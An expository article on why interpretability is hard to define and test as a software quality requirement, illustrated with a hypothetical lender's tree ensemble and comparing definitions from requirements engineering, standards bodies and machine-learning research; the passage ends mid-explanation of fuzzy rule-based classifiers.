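# Why interpretability is hard to define and test as a quality requirement for big data systems that use machine learning

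## What is a quality requirement, and how did interpretability become one for big data systems?

In software engineering, interpretability is how well a given person can understand a model or system for a given purpose. The term is used mostly in machine learning, where a program derives its own rules from past examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A bank that uses such a program to screen loan applications may want its staff to understand why the program rejected an applicant. Engineers have therefore begun to list interpretability among the qualities a system should have, alongside speed and reliability. They can specify speed with a number and check it with a clock, but they have no shared definition of interpretability or shared test for it. This is a problem for big data systems, where many decisions now depend on learned rules.

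### Requirements that engineers can check

A requirement states what somebody needs from a system. A functional requirement describes what the system does, such as "the system shall email the applicant a decision". A non-functional requirement describes how well the system does its work, such as how fast or securely. Many engineers prefer the name quality requirement, because "non-functional" understates what it covers. A quality attribute is the property that such a requirement is about, such as speed or security, and an acceptance criterion is the test for whether the system meets the requirement.

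The distinction between the two kinds is less clear than these definitions suggest. Glinz (2007) observed in *On Non-Functional Requirements* that requirements engineers had used the term "non-functional requirement" for more than 20 years without agreeing on what it means, or on how to elicit, document and validate such requirements. They agreed that these requirements can decide whether a project succeeds. Interpretability was therefore added to a category whose definition was already disputed.

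Some members of the category are easy to test all the same, and response time is probably the easiest. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, uses the example of a service that searches Shakespeare's works and should return results "quickly". The engineers replace the adverb with a target: the average search request should take less than 100 milliseconds. Targets of this kind have a simple general form,

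measured quantity ≤ target,

and anyone with access to the service can check one. Send it requests, record how long each takes, compute the average, compare.

Even here, someone has to make choices. Suppose 99 requests take 50 milliseconds each and one takes five seconds. The average is 99.5 milliseconds, so the service passes, even though one user in a hundred waited long enough to wonder whether it had crashed. An engineer who wants to prevent such delays will also set a limit for the slowest requests. People can disagree about the right limit, but once they choose one, two testers who run the same test under the same conditions should agree on whether the service passes.

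### Soft goals

Requirements engineers use the term soft goal for an aim that has no clear-cut criterion of success. A client who wants a new office system to be "flexible" has stated one. Nobody can prove that a system is flexible, but people can accept the system once the evidence for its flexibility is strong enough and the evidence against it is weak enough. To meet an aim well enough in this way is to "satisfice" it, a verb coined by the economist Herbert Simon.

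Engineers work with a soft goal by breaking it into narrower aims until they can match each one to a design decision. Flexibility in the office might mean letting staff share information, letting them switch between tasks, and leaving room for the firm to grow. The narrower aims also affect other goals. For example, opening every database to all staff makes their work more flexible but the firm's data less secure. The engineers look for a set of decisions that meets every soft goal well enough. Where the evidence is weak or conflicting, the people with a stake in the system have to decide.

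Soft and non-functional are different properties of a requirement. "The system shall schedule a meeting on request" is a functional requirement, but it is vague because it doesn't specify whether the system accepts requests for a Sunday or notifies the participants. Response time is a soft goal if the specification says only that the system must respond "quickly". It stops being soft when people accept a measurable quantity as a proxy for quickness and agree on a limit. Waiting time is such a natural proxy that hardly anyone objects to it. It is much less obvious what quantity to use for understanding, and anyone who tries to write a testable criterion for interpretability has to propose one.

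### A lender with 400 features and 500 trees

A big data system is software that collects, processes and analyses data that are too large or varied, or arrive too fast, for ordinary methods to handle. It usually runs on many machines at once because a single machine cannot keep up. The data pass through a pipeline, the chain of steps from raw data to decision.

A hypothetical lender draws on the application form, a credit bureau's file on the applicant, the applicant's bank transactions and its own records of past loans. Its engineers clean these data by removing duplicates and filling gaps, and join them into one record per applicant. The pipeline computes 400 features from each record. A feature is an input variable in the form the model receives, and it often combines several raw columns. For example, "share of income spent on debt repayments in the last 90 days" requires the transactions,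 an income figure and a rule for identifying which transactions are debt repayments.

The model itself is an ensemble of 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the features ("is the share of income spent on debt above 0.35?"), and each path through it ends in a score. During training, an algorithm chooses the questions and the scores by working through past loans whose outcome the lender knows. For a new applicant with feature values *x*, every tree *i* produces its own score *Tᵢ(x)*, and the system takes the average:

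*s(x) = (T₁(x) + T₂(x) + … + T₅₀₀(x)) / 500*

It approves the loan if *s(x)* reaches a cut-off that the lender has chosen, and refuses it otherwise.

None of this is secret inside the firm. An engineer can print all 500 trees, and each question in them is readable on its own. But if every path is six questions long, the score for a single applicant rests on 3,000 answers, and no one can hold those in mind and say what they amount to. In this sense the model is a black box: people can see its inputs and its outputs and cannot follow the route between them. (The phrase can also mean that a company keeps its model secret, which is a different problem with a different remedy.)

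The lender's specification sets a limit on response time in milliseconds and includes a load test to check it. The specification also says "the system shall be interpretable", but it doesn't state who must be able to interpret the system or how to test this, so the tester can't check whether the requirement is met.

### How the concern reached big data engineering

Engineers of big data systems were writing about the problem before they had agreed on a term for it. *A Collection of Software Engineering Challenges for Big Data System Development* (Hummel, Eichelberger and colleagues, 2018) lists 26 difficulties in building such systems. A working group of the German computing society developed the list over about a year of discussion and mutual review, drawing on members' own projects, consulting and the literature. One of the eight entries under quality assurance is the visualisation and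 "explainability" of results. According to the paper, experts may struggle to trace how a result arose even when the system displays it clearly, and deep learning (models built from many layers of simple computing units) makes this harder. This is the considered opinion of practitioners, who did not measure how often experts fail to trace a result or how much worse deep learning makes the problem.

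Two other entries on the list suggest that interpretability is not the only attribute that is hard to specify or test in practice. Hummel and colleagues noted that customers of big data systems often cannot say at the start what they want, because they do not yet know what analyses the data will allow. Even correctness, an established attribute with a seemingly precise definition, can be difficult to test when many processing steps depend on one another and nobody has exact results to compare against. Developers then check whether the output looks plausible instead.

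Two years later, interpretability appeared by name in a survey of the field, *Quality Assurance Technologies of Big Data Applications* (Ji, Li, Cao and colleagues, 2020). The survey was a systematic literature review, in which researchers search databases by a fixed procedure and record what they keep and why. Ji and colleagues wanted to know which quality attributes researchers concentrate on in big data applications and what techniques exist to ensure them. Their searches found 4,548 papers. After screening, following up references and screening again, they had 83 primary studies, published between 2012 and 2019.

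Most of those studies address at least one of five attributes. The review's table of attributes lists 19 studies for performance, 19 for availability, 16 for reliability, 15 for correctness and 5 for scalability, with a few studies counted twice. Eight more fall under "others". Ji and colleagues define performance as response time, the number of transactions per unit of time and the ability to keep up high-speed processing. Availability is the ability to perform a required function under stated conditions, and reliability is the ability to do so within a specified time. Correctness is the probability that the application gets things right. Scalability is the ability to maintain the quality of service as users and data grow.

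A machine can test another machine for all of these, with the partial exception of correctness. A typical example among the 83 is Zhenyu Liu's 2014 study of a system that monitors public opinion online. Liu had simulated users send requests, and recorded the average response time and the behaviour of the processor. Ji and colleagues summarise 17 such cases from their material and list measures such as latency, throughput, processor use and error rates, none of which captures what a person understood. Using a checklist of research quality, they also found that only 2.7 per cent of the studies described their observation units or research participants. The field was therefore well equipped to test response time but had little practice with studies involving human readers, which interpretability seems to require.

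Interpretability itself comes up late in the review, in a discussion of open challenges. As machine learning spreads through big data applications, Ji and colleagues write, new non-functional attributes are appearing, and they name two, fairness and interpretability. (By fairness they mean sharing storage and bandwidth evenly among the users of a computing system, which has nothing to do with treating loan applicants equally.) Their passage on interpretability is a few sentences long and contains four separate claims:

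1. Interpretability is a subjective concept, and people find it hard to reach a consensus on it.
2. It has two dimensions, semantics and complexity.
3. Researchers attend to performance indicators such as accuracy, but these "can only explain some problems", and the black-box part of the application remains hard to explain.
4. As the amount of data increases over time, the structure of the application becomes more complex, and this makes the system harder to interpret.

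They also found few papers on the new attributes and wrote that the research was "still in its infancy, lacking mature tools or technologies".

All four claims are plausible, but Ji and colleagues test none of them. They do not compare definitions to show that people disagree. They mention the two dimensions in half a sentence, without defining them or explaining how to measure them. Their remark about accuracy fits poorly with their own terminology, since they used "performance" to mean speed a few pages earlier. The claim about growth combines two separate steps, because more data need not mean a more complex structure. The lender's model has 400 features and 500 trees whether it was trained on one million past loans or ten million. It becomes more complex if the engineers respond to the new data by adding sources, features or trees. They may well do so, but that claim about engineers needs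 its own evidence.

The passage cites only one work on interpretability, a 2019 paper by Barsacchi and colleagues on fuzzy rule-based classifiers (models made of if-then rules with words such as "low income"), to support the statement that the subject deserves study. Peer review does not seem to have prompted any additions, since the passage appears almost word for word in the preprint that Zhang, Cao and Muccini (2020) posted that February under the same main title. By November the team had gained two authors and cut its research questions from five to four, but the sentences on interpretability were almost unchanged.

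The review's statement that there were few papers is based on its own search, which was not designed to find work on interpretability. The search covered only papers whose title, abstract or keywords mentioned big data, "application" or "system", and one of the terms "quality", "performance", "quality assurance" or "QA". A paper on how to explain a credit model to a loan officer could easily contain none of those last four terms. It is safer to conclude that by the end of 2019 people who described their work as quality assurance for big data had written very little about interpretability, not that there was a general shortage of research.

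Other quality attributes lack tools too. Ji and colleagues report finding no discussion of a mature tool dedicated to big data applications in any of the approaches they surveyed, for any attribute. A team that wanted to test reliability would also have had to build its own tool, but unlike a team testing interpretability, it would have known what the tool was supposed to measure.

### From a handful of attributes to thirty requirements

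The list of attributes has grown since Ji and colleagues named eleven, plus the two newer ones. *Classification and Challenges of Non-Functional Requirements in ML-Enabled Systems* (De Martino and Palomba, 2023) reviewed 69 studies of software with machine-learned parts and extracted 30 non-functional requirements. It sorts them into six classes: accuracy, efficiency, maintainability, resiliency, sustainability and usability.

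Some of the growth reflects the subject matter. Retrainability, the degree to which engineers can train a model on new data without losing much performance, applies only to software that learns. De Martino and Palomba give accuracy its own class and count it as non-functional because it is a criterion for judging how the system operates, and because earlier studies did so. Accuracy could also be called functional, since predicting correctly is what a model does, so the uncertainty Glinz described had not gone away. The rest of the growth probably comes from finer sorting. Robustness, reliability, stability and flexibility are separate entries, though each is about coping with some kind of disturbance or change. The two reviewers also had to use their own judgement where a study did not name a requirement outright, as when they filed one study's mention of battery drain under sustainability,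 so another pair might have ended up with 25 entries, or 40.

Interpretability is now an established entry on the list, though not a prominent one. Of the 69 studies, 53 cover accuracy, 36 cover robustness and 19 cover fairness, meaning unbiased predictions across groups of people. Interpretability appears in 8, explainability in 6 and transparency in 4. Some studies cover more than one of these last three, so together they account for 14 of the 69. That is a much larger share than the single paper among 83 in the earlier review, but the difference doesn't establish a trend, because one review covers big data applications and the other covers systems that use machine learning. Both reviews count what researchers chose to write about, so they don't show how often customers put interpretability into a specification.

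De Martino and Palomba also give definitions, which the 2020 passage did not. They define performance as a system's ability to act "within defined time or throughput bounds", so the bounds can be given as numbers. They define interpretability as the degree to which people can explain a model's predictions and its decision-making process "in terms of causality or human-understandable concepts". Explainability is the degree to which humans can explain and understand the predictions, and transparency is the degree to which humans can understand and evaluate the model's inner workings and decision-making process. All three are matters of degree, but their definitions don't include a unit or a threshold, or specify which humans. They also overlap so much that the lender's engineers could not be sure which of the three their one-sentence requirement refers to.

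## Do the people who ask for interpretability mean the same thing?

If the lender's engineers looked beyond De Martino and Palomba's list, they would find definitions that contradict each other, so the same system could satisfy one and fail another.

### Seven definitions side by side

Some candidate definitions come from requirements engineering. Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff (2022), in *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, defined every quality attribute that practitioners had called important in earlier interviews. They drew on their own experience and a small sample of papers, websites, blogs and forums. Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, needed a definition because they propose to verify interpretability requirements by checking that engineers have kept certain records of a model's data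 and training.

Standards bodies use their own terms. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) is a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is now revising the framework. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) is a technical specification from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations. ISO and IEC admit in its introduction that the field suffers from "a certain terminological inconsistency", and they adopt "explainability" as the umbrella term. The draft they circulated in March 2025 also defines "intrinsic interpretability".

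Machine-learning researchers have written many more definitions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) surveys about 400 publications and finds no common understanding of either interpretability or explainability. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) adapts an existing definition rather than adding another.

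| Source | Term and meaning | Object | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habibullah and colleagues | Interpretability: extracting relevant knowledge about relationships in the data or learned by the model | Data and model | Not named |
| Vonderhaar and colleagues | Interpretability: methods for understanding the patterns that underlie the data | Data | Users of the model |
| NIST | Interpretability: what a system's output means, given the purpose of the system | Output | Operators, overseers and users |
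| ISO/IEC, published text | Explainability: a property that lets people comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour | Whole system | "A given human audience" |
| ISO/IEC, draft | Intrinsic interpretability: the model's structure or content holds its criteria and decision process in intelligible form | Model | Not named |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Interpretability: how far a model makes sense | Model | A human observer |
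| Leblanc | Interpretability: how well someone can understand the decision process from the model alone | Model, on a given task | A given person |

The biggest differences are in the third column. According to Vonderhaar and colleagues, interpretability gives insight into the data and explainability gives insight into the model. At the lender, an insight into the data might be that past borrowers who spent over a third of their income on debt defaulted more often, while an insight into the model might be that it lowers the score of anyone who spends more than 35% of their income on debt. Either can be true without the other, because a model can miss a pattern in its data or exaggerate one.

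Vonderhaar and colleagues do not keep to this distinction themselves. They call simple models inherently interpretable because people can simulate their behavior, and they list SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction, as an interpretability method. Simulating a model and applying SHAP both seem to give insight into the model, which they define as explainability. The word "explanation" is similarly ambiguous. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin points out that machine-learning researchers use it to mean an understanding of how a model works, as opposed to how the world works, and calls the terminology misleading.

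Habibullah and colleagues note that a quality requirement may apply not only to the training data or the trained model but also to the learning algorithm, the model's results, or the larger system that acts on those results. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, proposes to classify kinds of interpretability by both the part of a machine-learning system that people want to explain and the part they use to explain it. For example, the lender could explain a refusal by pointing to the trees that produced the score, or to similar loans in the training data that went unpaid.

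### One system, opposite verdicts

Suppose the lender replaces its 500 trees with a scorecard that adds up points for six features, and the engineers provide only a one-page printout of it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe interpretability as a passive characteristic, meaning that the model makes sense to somebody who looks at it. They describe explainability as an active one, meaning that the model does something to clarify its workings. By these definitions, the scorecard is interpretable but not explainable.

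NIST's framework would lead to nearly the opposite conclusion. It defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms by which a system operates, and the printed scorecard is such a representation. Interpretability, however, concerns what the output means to its user, and an applicant who learns only that the score was 412 does not know what that means. The scorecard would therefore be explainable but, for this applicant, not interpretable. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues have a glossary entry that defines interpretability as the ability to explain or to provide meaning in understandable terms, which is closer to NIST's usage than to their own description a few lines earlier.

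The original ensemble of 500 trees creates a different conflict. Suppose an engineer plots the average score against the share of income spent on debt and finds that it drops sharply at 35 per cent. The engineer has extracted relevant knowledge about a relationship the model learned, which is what Habibullah and colleagues mean by interpretability. Leblanc requires that a person be able to understand the decision process from the model alone, without a separate method, and nobody can do that with 500 trees. If the requirement is only "the system shall be interpretable", the ensemble therefore meets it under the first definition and violates it under the second, even though both parties agree on every fact about the system.

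The reasoning behind NIST's wording is in Broniatowski (2021), *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the institute that draws on experimental psychology. Broniatowski argues that interpretability and explainability are distinct requirements because people form separate mental representations of something's bottom-line meaning and of the detailed mechanism behind it. In one example, an algorithm recommends rejecting a rental applicant. An explanation lists the formula's coefficients, inserts the applicant's values and shows that the result falls below the cut-off. An interpretation is that the applicant looks like a risk because they have no rental history, and it suggests building one up as a remedy.

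The distinction usefully separates what a programmer needs from what an applicant needs, but it is harder to apply than it looks. In the same example, a human landlord says that the application failed because the applicant has no rental history. Broniatowski also classes this reply as an explanation, although it contains the same information as the interpretation. A tester who received that sentence from the lender's system would struggle to say which of the two requirements it met.

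### Why people want interpretability

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) asked what people hope to gain from interpretability. Lipton had noticed that papers often called a model interpretable without saying what that meant. Either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined. After reviewing the literature, Lipton concluded that the term was ill-defined and covered several distinct ideas.

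Researchers usually judge a model by comparing its predictions with the correct answers on data held back from training. If that score measured everything people cared about, they would have no reason to ask for an interpretation as well. Lipton infers that people, whatever their motive, ask for one when the score leaves out something that matters in actual use, and finds five such things in the literature.

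One reason people ask for interpretability is trust, which can mean different things. If trusting a model means being confident that it predicts accurately, a high enough accuracy figure should suffice and interpretability adds nothing. But a credit officer may also want to know which cases the model gets wrong. The lender loses nothing by handing over the decision if the model errs only where officers also err, but officers should keep checking if it errs on applications that any officer would get right.

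Another motive is to find causes. Researchers hope that inspecting the associations a model has learned will suggest hypotheses to test by experiment. A third motive is to find out whether a model will still work when conditions change. Lipton describes a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed aggressive treatment would have withheld it from asthmatic patients, even though that treatment had kept them alive.

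Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, gives interpretability as a reason for training its models with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. But some of the features are easy to manipulate. For example, borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit without spending more, which makes them no better able to repay. Being able to read the formula helps lenders spot this weakness, but it also helps borrowers exploit it.

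The remaining motives are informativeness and fairness. A model that supports a human decision-maker may be more useful if it provides more than an answer, just as a doctoral student learns little from an adviser who only names a suitable conference. People who worry that a model discriminates often ask for an interpretation because an accuracy figure doesn't reassure them. Lipton adds that for those affected to contest a decision, the explanation must give clear reasoning based on claims that can be shown to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision if they are.

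### Simulatability and Lipton's other notions

Lipton examined what researchers meant when they called a model interpretable. Some meant transparency, which is an understanding of how the model works. Lipton distinguished three forms of transparency, according to whether people understand the whole model, its parts or the training procedure. Other researchers meant post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training.

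A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the input data and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Lipton notes that simulatability could refer to either the size of the whole model or the work needed for one prediction, which differ greatly for decision trees. Each of the lender's 500 trees has six questions on every path, so it contains 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 questions. Together the trees contain 31,500 questions, of which 3,000 are used to score one applicant. At five seconds per question, a person would need a little over four hours to work out that score and almost 44 hours to read the whole model. A single tree would take half a minute to apply and about five minutes to read.

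Lipton accepts that "reasonable" time is subjective but suggests that the limits of human cognition confine the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. Half a minute and four hours differ by less than three orders of magnitude, so somebody at the lender still has to choose a limit. The notion also implies that no type of model is interpretable by nature. For example, a rule list with thousands of entries may be harder to simulate than a small neural network.

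Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The question "Is the share of income spent on debt above 0.35?" meets this standard, but a question about a feature that the credit bureau supplies under a code number does not. A part can also seem clearer than it is. When a linear model predicts flu by adding up weighted features, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the features also include old age or a weak immune system. Someone who reads that weight on its own may draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

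Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training reaches a unique solution, even on new data. They have no such guarantee for deep neural networks. The lender's ensemble probably lacks it too. The usual procedures for building an ensemble choose questions one at a time and draw random samples of the past loans, so a second run can produce 500 different trees.

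Later writers have kept Lipton's three terms but changed the meaning of "algorithmic transparency". *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) defines it as the ability to understand the procedure by which a model generates its output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability ill-defined and credits its framework partly to Lipton, but it applies "algorithmic transparency" to models whose mathematical process can be fully examined from input to output. The lender's engineers can inspect every step from an applicant's record to the score, so the ensemble arguably meets the newer definitions, but it fails Lipton's. A team that uses a technical term to avoid the vagueness of "interpretable" therefore still has to say whose definition it means.

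Post-hoc explanations include text, pictures of what a model has learned, accounts of which inputs mattered for one prediction, and lists of similar cases. Lipton points out that people explain their own decisions this way, since they can't observe the mechanism of their brains. Post-hoc explanations let engineers keep an opaque model and its accuracy, but a method designed to satisfy its audience may learn to produce accounts that are plausible and misleading.

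### An applicant, a credit officer, a data engineer and an auditor

People who deal with the lender's system need different things from this list. A refused applicant wants to know whether the decision rests on a mistake and what would change it. Most applicants would have no use for the ability to simulate 500 trees. A short post-hoc explanation of their own case might help, if it makes claims they can check, such as "your repayments took up 41 per cent of your income".

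The credit officer who hears the applicant's appeal has to decide whether to overrule the system, and so needs to know what the score means and in what kinds of case it tends to be wrong. With a scorecard small enough to simulate, the officer could recalculate the score and see how much a corrected income figure would change it. With the ensemble, the officer could look at how loans to similar past applicants turned out, which is informative but doesn't show how the model reached its score.

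If the average score falls overnight because one of the transaction feeds has started reporting amounts in cents, the data engineer has to examine each feature separately to find the one that changed. Well-written letters to applicants won't help with that, so the engineer needs decomposability in the pipeline as well as the model.

An auditor is less interested in any single case than in whether the system treats groups of applicants acceptably and will continue to after the lender retrains it. Algorithmic transparency helps the auditor judge the effect of retraining, but a table of approval and default rates may be more useful for comparing groups than any view of the model's workings.

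The lender could therefore satisfy the applicant without helping the engineer, or the other way round. For *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, Vogelsang and Borg (2019) interviewed four data scientists for about an hour each. One of them, who had more than 20 years of experience and worked on systems for cars, drew part of this distinction when describing explainability. He or she separated the need to explain the model, meaning what it has learned, from the need to explain its individual predictions. The auditor's questions are mostly about the model, and the applicant's are mostly about the prediction.

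Another interviewee, a data scientist, built applications for assessing creditworthiness, which is much the same problem as the hypothetical lender's. The data scientist's team often restricted its models so that it could derive explanations from them. Customers usually preferred the restricted models, despite their lower predictive power. A third interviewee tried to keep the number of features small for the same reason. Vogelsang and Borg observed that researchers concentrate on how to explain models and decisions, and neglect when explanations are needed. They think requirements engineers should ask users about this.

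Four interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and because all four people were data scientists, the interviews give only second-hand evidence of what customers prefer. They do show that by 2019 some practitioners distinguished two needs that both went by the name "interpretability", and that the preference for explainable models in at least one finance team was strong enough to reduce accuracy.

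### Should engineers drop the word?

If the needs are so different, it may be better to name them directly. Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020), a philosophy paper, argues for this in two steps. The first is that "interpretability" and related words lack a precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can judge whether a technical property, such as having few parameters, is a correct formal definition of it.

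Second, people seldom want interpretability for its own sake. They want it for some other purpose, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, which they may be able to achieve without it. Krishnan objects that talk of a "black box problem" presents interpretability, one possible solution, as the problem itself, which discourages people from looking for other solutions. Where possible, people should discuss their goals directly.

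The auditor's case supports the argument, because the auditor can check whether the lender approves equally creditworthy men and women at equal rates by comparing the rates. Leblanc, who defends interpretable models, agrees that nobody can certify a model's fairness by reading it. A model that never receives an applicant's sex can still pick it up from harmless-looking features through relationships nobody has noticed, and a reader sees only how the model uses those features. Researchers therefore mostly establish fairness with statistics.

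The applicant's case is harder to handle in this way. Someone who wants to dispute a refusal needs to know the grounds for it, and statistics about other applicants do not supply them. The lender could have an officer decide the appeal afresh from the documents, which would give the applicant a justified decision without interpreting the model. But that would take staff time on every appeal, and the system would repeat the same error with the next applicant. The data engineer's case is harder still, because finding a fault in a system usually requires some understanding of how it works. Krishnan's claim is about many, not all, of the cases in which people cite a black box problem, so these two may be exceptions.

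A more general reply to the first step of the argument, about meaning, is that engineers can specify a property even when it depends on the person and the task. They do this with usability, which Habibullah and colleagues define as how effectively users can learn and use a system. No system is usable for everybody and every purpose, so engineers name the users, the task and the level of success they expect. For instance, they might require that nine out of ten newly hired clerks can enter an application within five minutes without help.

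Broniatowski groups interpretability with the properties that systems engineers call "ilities", such as flexibility and survivability. Engineers have long struggled with ambiguous terms and synonyms for these properties. Broniatowski writes that two decades of research have found them hard to measure in a standard way, because they depend on context and on what people value, but concludes that they matter enough to justify standards if the standards are flexible.

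Researchers have already measured simulatability by testing people. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that showed people mathematical formulas, asked multiple-choice questions about the output, and used the proportion of correct answers as the measure. An earlier experiment that the paper cites used the gap between a person's estimate of the output and the true value. The paper notes that no fixed protocol exists, so two teams may get different figures for the same model. But each figure measures what people did, rather than just how clear they found the formula.

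Ji and colleagues called interpretability "subjective" in their 2020 review without saying what they meant. Leblanc uses the word in a strong sense, arguing that interpretability is an opinion because it depends on how a judge makes sense of a model and on the judge's preferences. But variation between people doesn't by itself make interpretability an opinion. Whether a shelf is within reach also depends on who is reaching, and anyone can check by watching them try. The lender would collect opinions if it asked officers whether they find the scorecard clear, but it could mark their answers right or wrong if it asked them to work out the decision for 20 applicants.

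The comparison with usability answers only half of Krishnan's objection. It shows that engineers can define interpretability precisely for a particular requirement, but not that the definition serves the requirement's purpose. All the lender's officers might predict the scorecard's decisions perfectly while the scorecard discriminated against one group of applicants, and a test of how well they predicted would not reveal the discrimination. Lipton recommends that anyone who makes a claim about interpretability fix a specific definition, and that anyone who offers post-hoc explanations also state an objective and show that the explanations achieve it. The second recommendation addresses the half of Krishnan's objection that a definition alone leaves open.

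### An attempt at unified definitions

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, August 2026) tried to reconcile the competing definitions. It compared four existing definitions of an explanation, one of which Schwammberger had co-written, and merged them. Under the merged definition, information counts as an explanation if it helps a representative of a target group understand a matter, given a context and a goal. A system is explainable if it or another system has the means to produce such an explanation. For example, a phone app could tell its owner that the coffee machine rejected an order because it was cleaning itself.

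The lender's engineers could fill in these letters. *G* might be refused applicants without financial training, *R* a typical member of that group, *X* the refusal, *C* the letter that announces it, and *θ* a well-founded decision on whether to appeal. For the data engineer, almost every entry would change. The definition works well as a checklist because the engineers can see what they have forgotten to specify, which is every entry if the requirement is only "The system shall be interpretable."

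Leue and colleagues then tighten the definition. Their final version requires the information to be provably correct and to contribute measurably to understanding, on the grounds that explanations built on false information are undesirable. The draft specification from ISO/IEC is more permissive. It allows an explanation to give either a rationale, meaning something that affected the system's decision, or a justification, meaning information that would be sufficient to choose that decision whether or not it played any part. Suppose the lender tells an applicant that a high debt share is sufficient grounds for refusal, when the trees in fact reacted to something else. That could count as an explanation under the draft, but Leue and colleagues would have to reject it as an account of what the system did.

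The proposal by Leue and colleagues does not settle the dispute. It unifies "explanation" and "explainable system" but gives interpretability only a one-line definition adapted from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. The four definitions it merges come from research on explainable systems and do not include the wording of NIST or ISO/IEC. They say they chose definitions with a focus on formal terms and did not search the literature systematically. They tried out their list of requirements on two imagined scenarios at a road junction, without human participants. The proposal also depends on the word "understand", which they take to mean having one or more abilities, ranging from recognising content to designing it. Whoever writes the requirement must still decide which ability the applicant or the officer should have.

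### Disagreeing about a word and disagreeing about a need

Two people can check whether they disagree only about a word by stating their requests without it. An engineer who follows Vonderhaar and colleagues would then ask to see which patterns the data contain, and one who follows NIST would ask what a score of 412 means for the decision at hand. The lender could provide both. The engineers disagreed only about which request to call "interpretability", and writing out both requests settles the dispute. Most of the conflicts in the table are probably of this kind.

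Ji and colleagues were therefore right that people find it hard to agree on what interpretability means, and the evidence for this is stronger now than in 2020. Two international standards organisations have acknowledged the inconsistency in print, and researchers were still calling the term ill-defined in 2026. But a shared definition would remove less of the difficulty than Ji and colleagues implied, because some of the disagreements would remain.

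The finance team in Vogelsang and Borg's interviews gave up predictive power for models that it could explain. Another lender might define interpretability the same way and still refuse that trade, because less accurate predictions mean more unpaid loans and more refusals of people who would have repaid. Leblanc cites the argument that people who ask for explanations and people who provide them usually have opposing incentives. A refused applicant wants the exact grounds and threshold, but the lender may want to withhold the threshold because the next applicant could meet it by raising a credit limit instead of paying off a debt.

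## What are the semantic and complexity dimensions, and where do they come from?

The complexity dimension of interpretability is how much a reader has to take in, such as the number of rules in a model. The semantic dimension is whether the model's words mean the same to the reader as they do in the model. A lender could build a short model that uses "low income" in a way no credit officer would recognise, or one that uses every word properly but has thousands of rules. *Quality Assurance Technologies of Big Data Applications*, the 2020 review, names both dimensions but does not define them.

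### A probable source

The split between semantics and complexity probably comes from research on fuzzy systems, which are models that reason with graded words. The only work on interpretability that Ji and colleagues cite is *Optimizing Partition Granularity, Membership Function Parameters, and Rule Bases of Fuzzy Classifiers*, by Barsacchi, Bechini and colleagues. That paper calls interpretability "a subjective concept", says a worldwide definition is hard to find, and then introduces "the two distinct dimensions of semantics and complexity". The review by Ji and colleagues has the same three ideas in the same order and nearly the same words, with "different" in place of "distinct". The connection is still an inference, because the review cites the paper in a later sentence, about why the subject deserves study.

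Barsacchi and colleagues credit the split between semantic and complexity dimensions to *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*, a 2011 survey by Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera. The survey covers only this family of models and lists specific measures for each dimension. Ji and colleagues applied the two dimensions to big data applications in general and left out the measures. To understand what the dimensions originally meant, readers need to know how a fuzzy model works.

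### How a fuzzy rule-based classifier decides

A fuzzy rule-based classifier uses if-then rules whose terms, such as "low income", can apply to a case to a degree between 0 and 1. An ordinary rule needs a cut-off. If "low income" means less than 30 thousand a year, someone earning 29.9 thousand has a low income and someone earning 30.1 thousand does not. In a fuzzy rule, the degree to which "low income" applies falls gradually as income rises.

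A membership function gives the degree to which each value satisfies a word. Suppose that applicants earn between 0 and 100 thousand a year and the lender uses three words. "Low" peaks at 0, "medium" at 50 and "high" at 100, and each function falls in a straight line to zero at the neighbouring peak. For an income *x* of up to 50 thousand,

μ_low(*x*) = (50 − *x*) / 50 and μ_medium(*x*) = *x* / 50.

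An income of 40 is therefore low to degree 0.2 and medium to degree 0.8. The membership functions for one variable together form a fuzzy partition, and we will call this one partition A. Its degrees add up to 1 at every income, so it is a strong partition, the kind Barsacchi and colleagues use.

The lender defines the same three words for the share of income spent on debt, with peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1. A share of 0.3 is low to degree 0.4 and medium to degree 0.6. The model has three rules:

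1. If income is low and debt share is medium, refuse.
2. If income is medium and debt share is medium, approve.
3. If debt share is high, refuse.

Each rule fires to a degree, which the classifier of Barsacchi and colleagues computes by multiplying the degrees of the rule's conditions:

*w*(*x*) = μ₁(*x*₁) × μ₂(*x*₂) × …

For an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt share of 0.3, rule 1 fires to degree 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and rule 2 to degree 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Rule 3 doesn't fire. The classifier uses the rule with the highest degree, rule 2, so the lender approves the loan. If two rules tie, the classifier uses the one earlier in the list. If no rule fires, it outputs the most frequent class.

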